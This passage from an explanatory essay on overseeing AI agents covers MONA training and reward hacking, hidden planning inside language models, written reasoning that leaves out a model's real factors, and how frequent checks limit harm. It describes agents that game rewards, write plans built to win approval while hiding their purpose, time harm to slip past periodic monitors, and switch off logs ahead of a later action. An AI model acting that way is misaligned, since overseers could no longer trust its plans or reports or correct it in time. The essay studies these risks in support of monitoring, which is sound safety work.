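The paper describes an intermediate version that optimises M steps of reward and then adds the approval at the end. This has the same form as a planning objective with a look-ahead of M and a terminal condition. A larger M usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, though not always. In one small example, an agent that optimises one step earns 91 points, while an agent that optimises two steps ends up with −91 because a second step that looks good leads to a bad outcome.

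Another difficulty is where the approval comes from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in that test with approval from simple learned classifiers:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

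The first two rows come from data released with the original work. The zero in the last row is weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training could have produced either a competent agent or a new hack.

Even the original language model tests had only two steps per task, far fewer than a two-week migration would take. MONA would also need people, or models they trust, to judge a very large number of steps. Reviewers often miss flaws in plausible plans, which is a serious problem when a single step is harmful but less so for long schemes, because an overseer can withhold credit for a scheme's benefit without noticing the scheme.

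Removing an incentive from one stage of training doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the aim. The model may have learned the aim from other training, or found the first half of a hack by accident. A company that buys a model usually can't change how it was trained, so the company has to rely on what it can observe, including the plan.

### Is the written plan the real one?

A model can be working towards something that doesn't appear in its text. The clearest evidence comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Because a language model produces text one word at a time, it could have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

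Internal features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the poem's second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and boosted one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other points had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

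Smaller models often don't plan even one line ahead for a rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as doing hidden planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For instance, a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

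Researchers can also mistake information in a model's internal states for a plan the model is using. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of models in three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they altered those states, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. So the evidence establishes that hidden planning exists over short stretches of text, and some of it suggests that such planning grows with scale, but it doesn't establish that agents secretly plan whole projects.

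Written reasoning can mislead in a more ordinary way. When researchers nudge models towards a wrong answer, the models frequently write explanations that justify it. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that a model that does this must be considering the answer before it writes the explanation. Models can also leave out a factor in their decisions when they have no incentive to hide it. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still left nationality out of its summaries while using it in its decisions, probably because earlier training had made it less likely to mention nationality.

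One reason to trust written reasoning, that models needed to write out their working on hard problems, is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Choosing a misleading reason to switch off a log would probably take a person much less than 40 minutes, although skill at mental arithmetic and algebra may not carry over to planning.

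More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

Written reasoning can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make the reasoning less informative. For example, developers might train the database agent on both the manager's approvals and the final outcome. The MONA results suggest that this could teach the agent to write plans that get approved, whether or not they describe what it is doing.

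Sub-goals in ordinary language have the same weakness, since a reviewer can understand every word of a plan that leaves out its purpose. Even so, the plan restricts what the agent can do if the harness refuses any command that doesn't belong to an approved stage. This doesn't help when a permitted action serves both the approved purpose and a hidden one.

### What a short segment still limits

Even if short segments don't change the agent's aims, they limit how much it can do before someone has a chance to stop it. Suppose an agent corrupts 400 records an hour during an 80-hour job, whether because of a bad aim or a broken script. If nobody checks until the end, it corrupts 32,000 records. If someone checks after every 8 hours of work and has a 50% chance of noticing the problem each time, the agent corrupts about 6,400 on average before someone notices.

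Unlike a broken script, however, an agent with an aim can choose when to act. It might behave perfectly through nine checks and cause harm in the tenth segment, or spread a scheme over several segments so that each looks harmless. The 50% figure could then be far too optimistic. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. Stopping every evening therefore helps only if monitoring detects the behaviour before the harm becomes permanent.

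Where both conditions hold, the manager doesn't have to work out what the agent is pursuing. Suppose the approved plan requires the log to stay on, and ordinary software outside the agent's control checks this every evening. If the agent switches the log off on Monday to prepare for something it plans to do on Friday, the check detects this on Monday night. The old copy still exists, so the company can compare the records, correct the errors and turn the log back on without learning why the agent did it. With a two-week commitment and no check until the end, the company would discover the missing log only after the old copy had been deleted.
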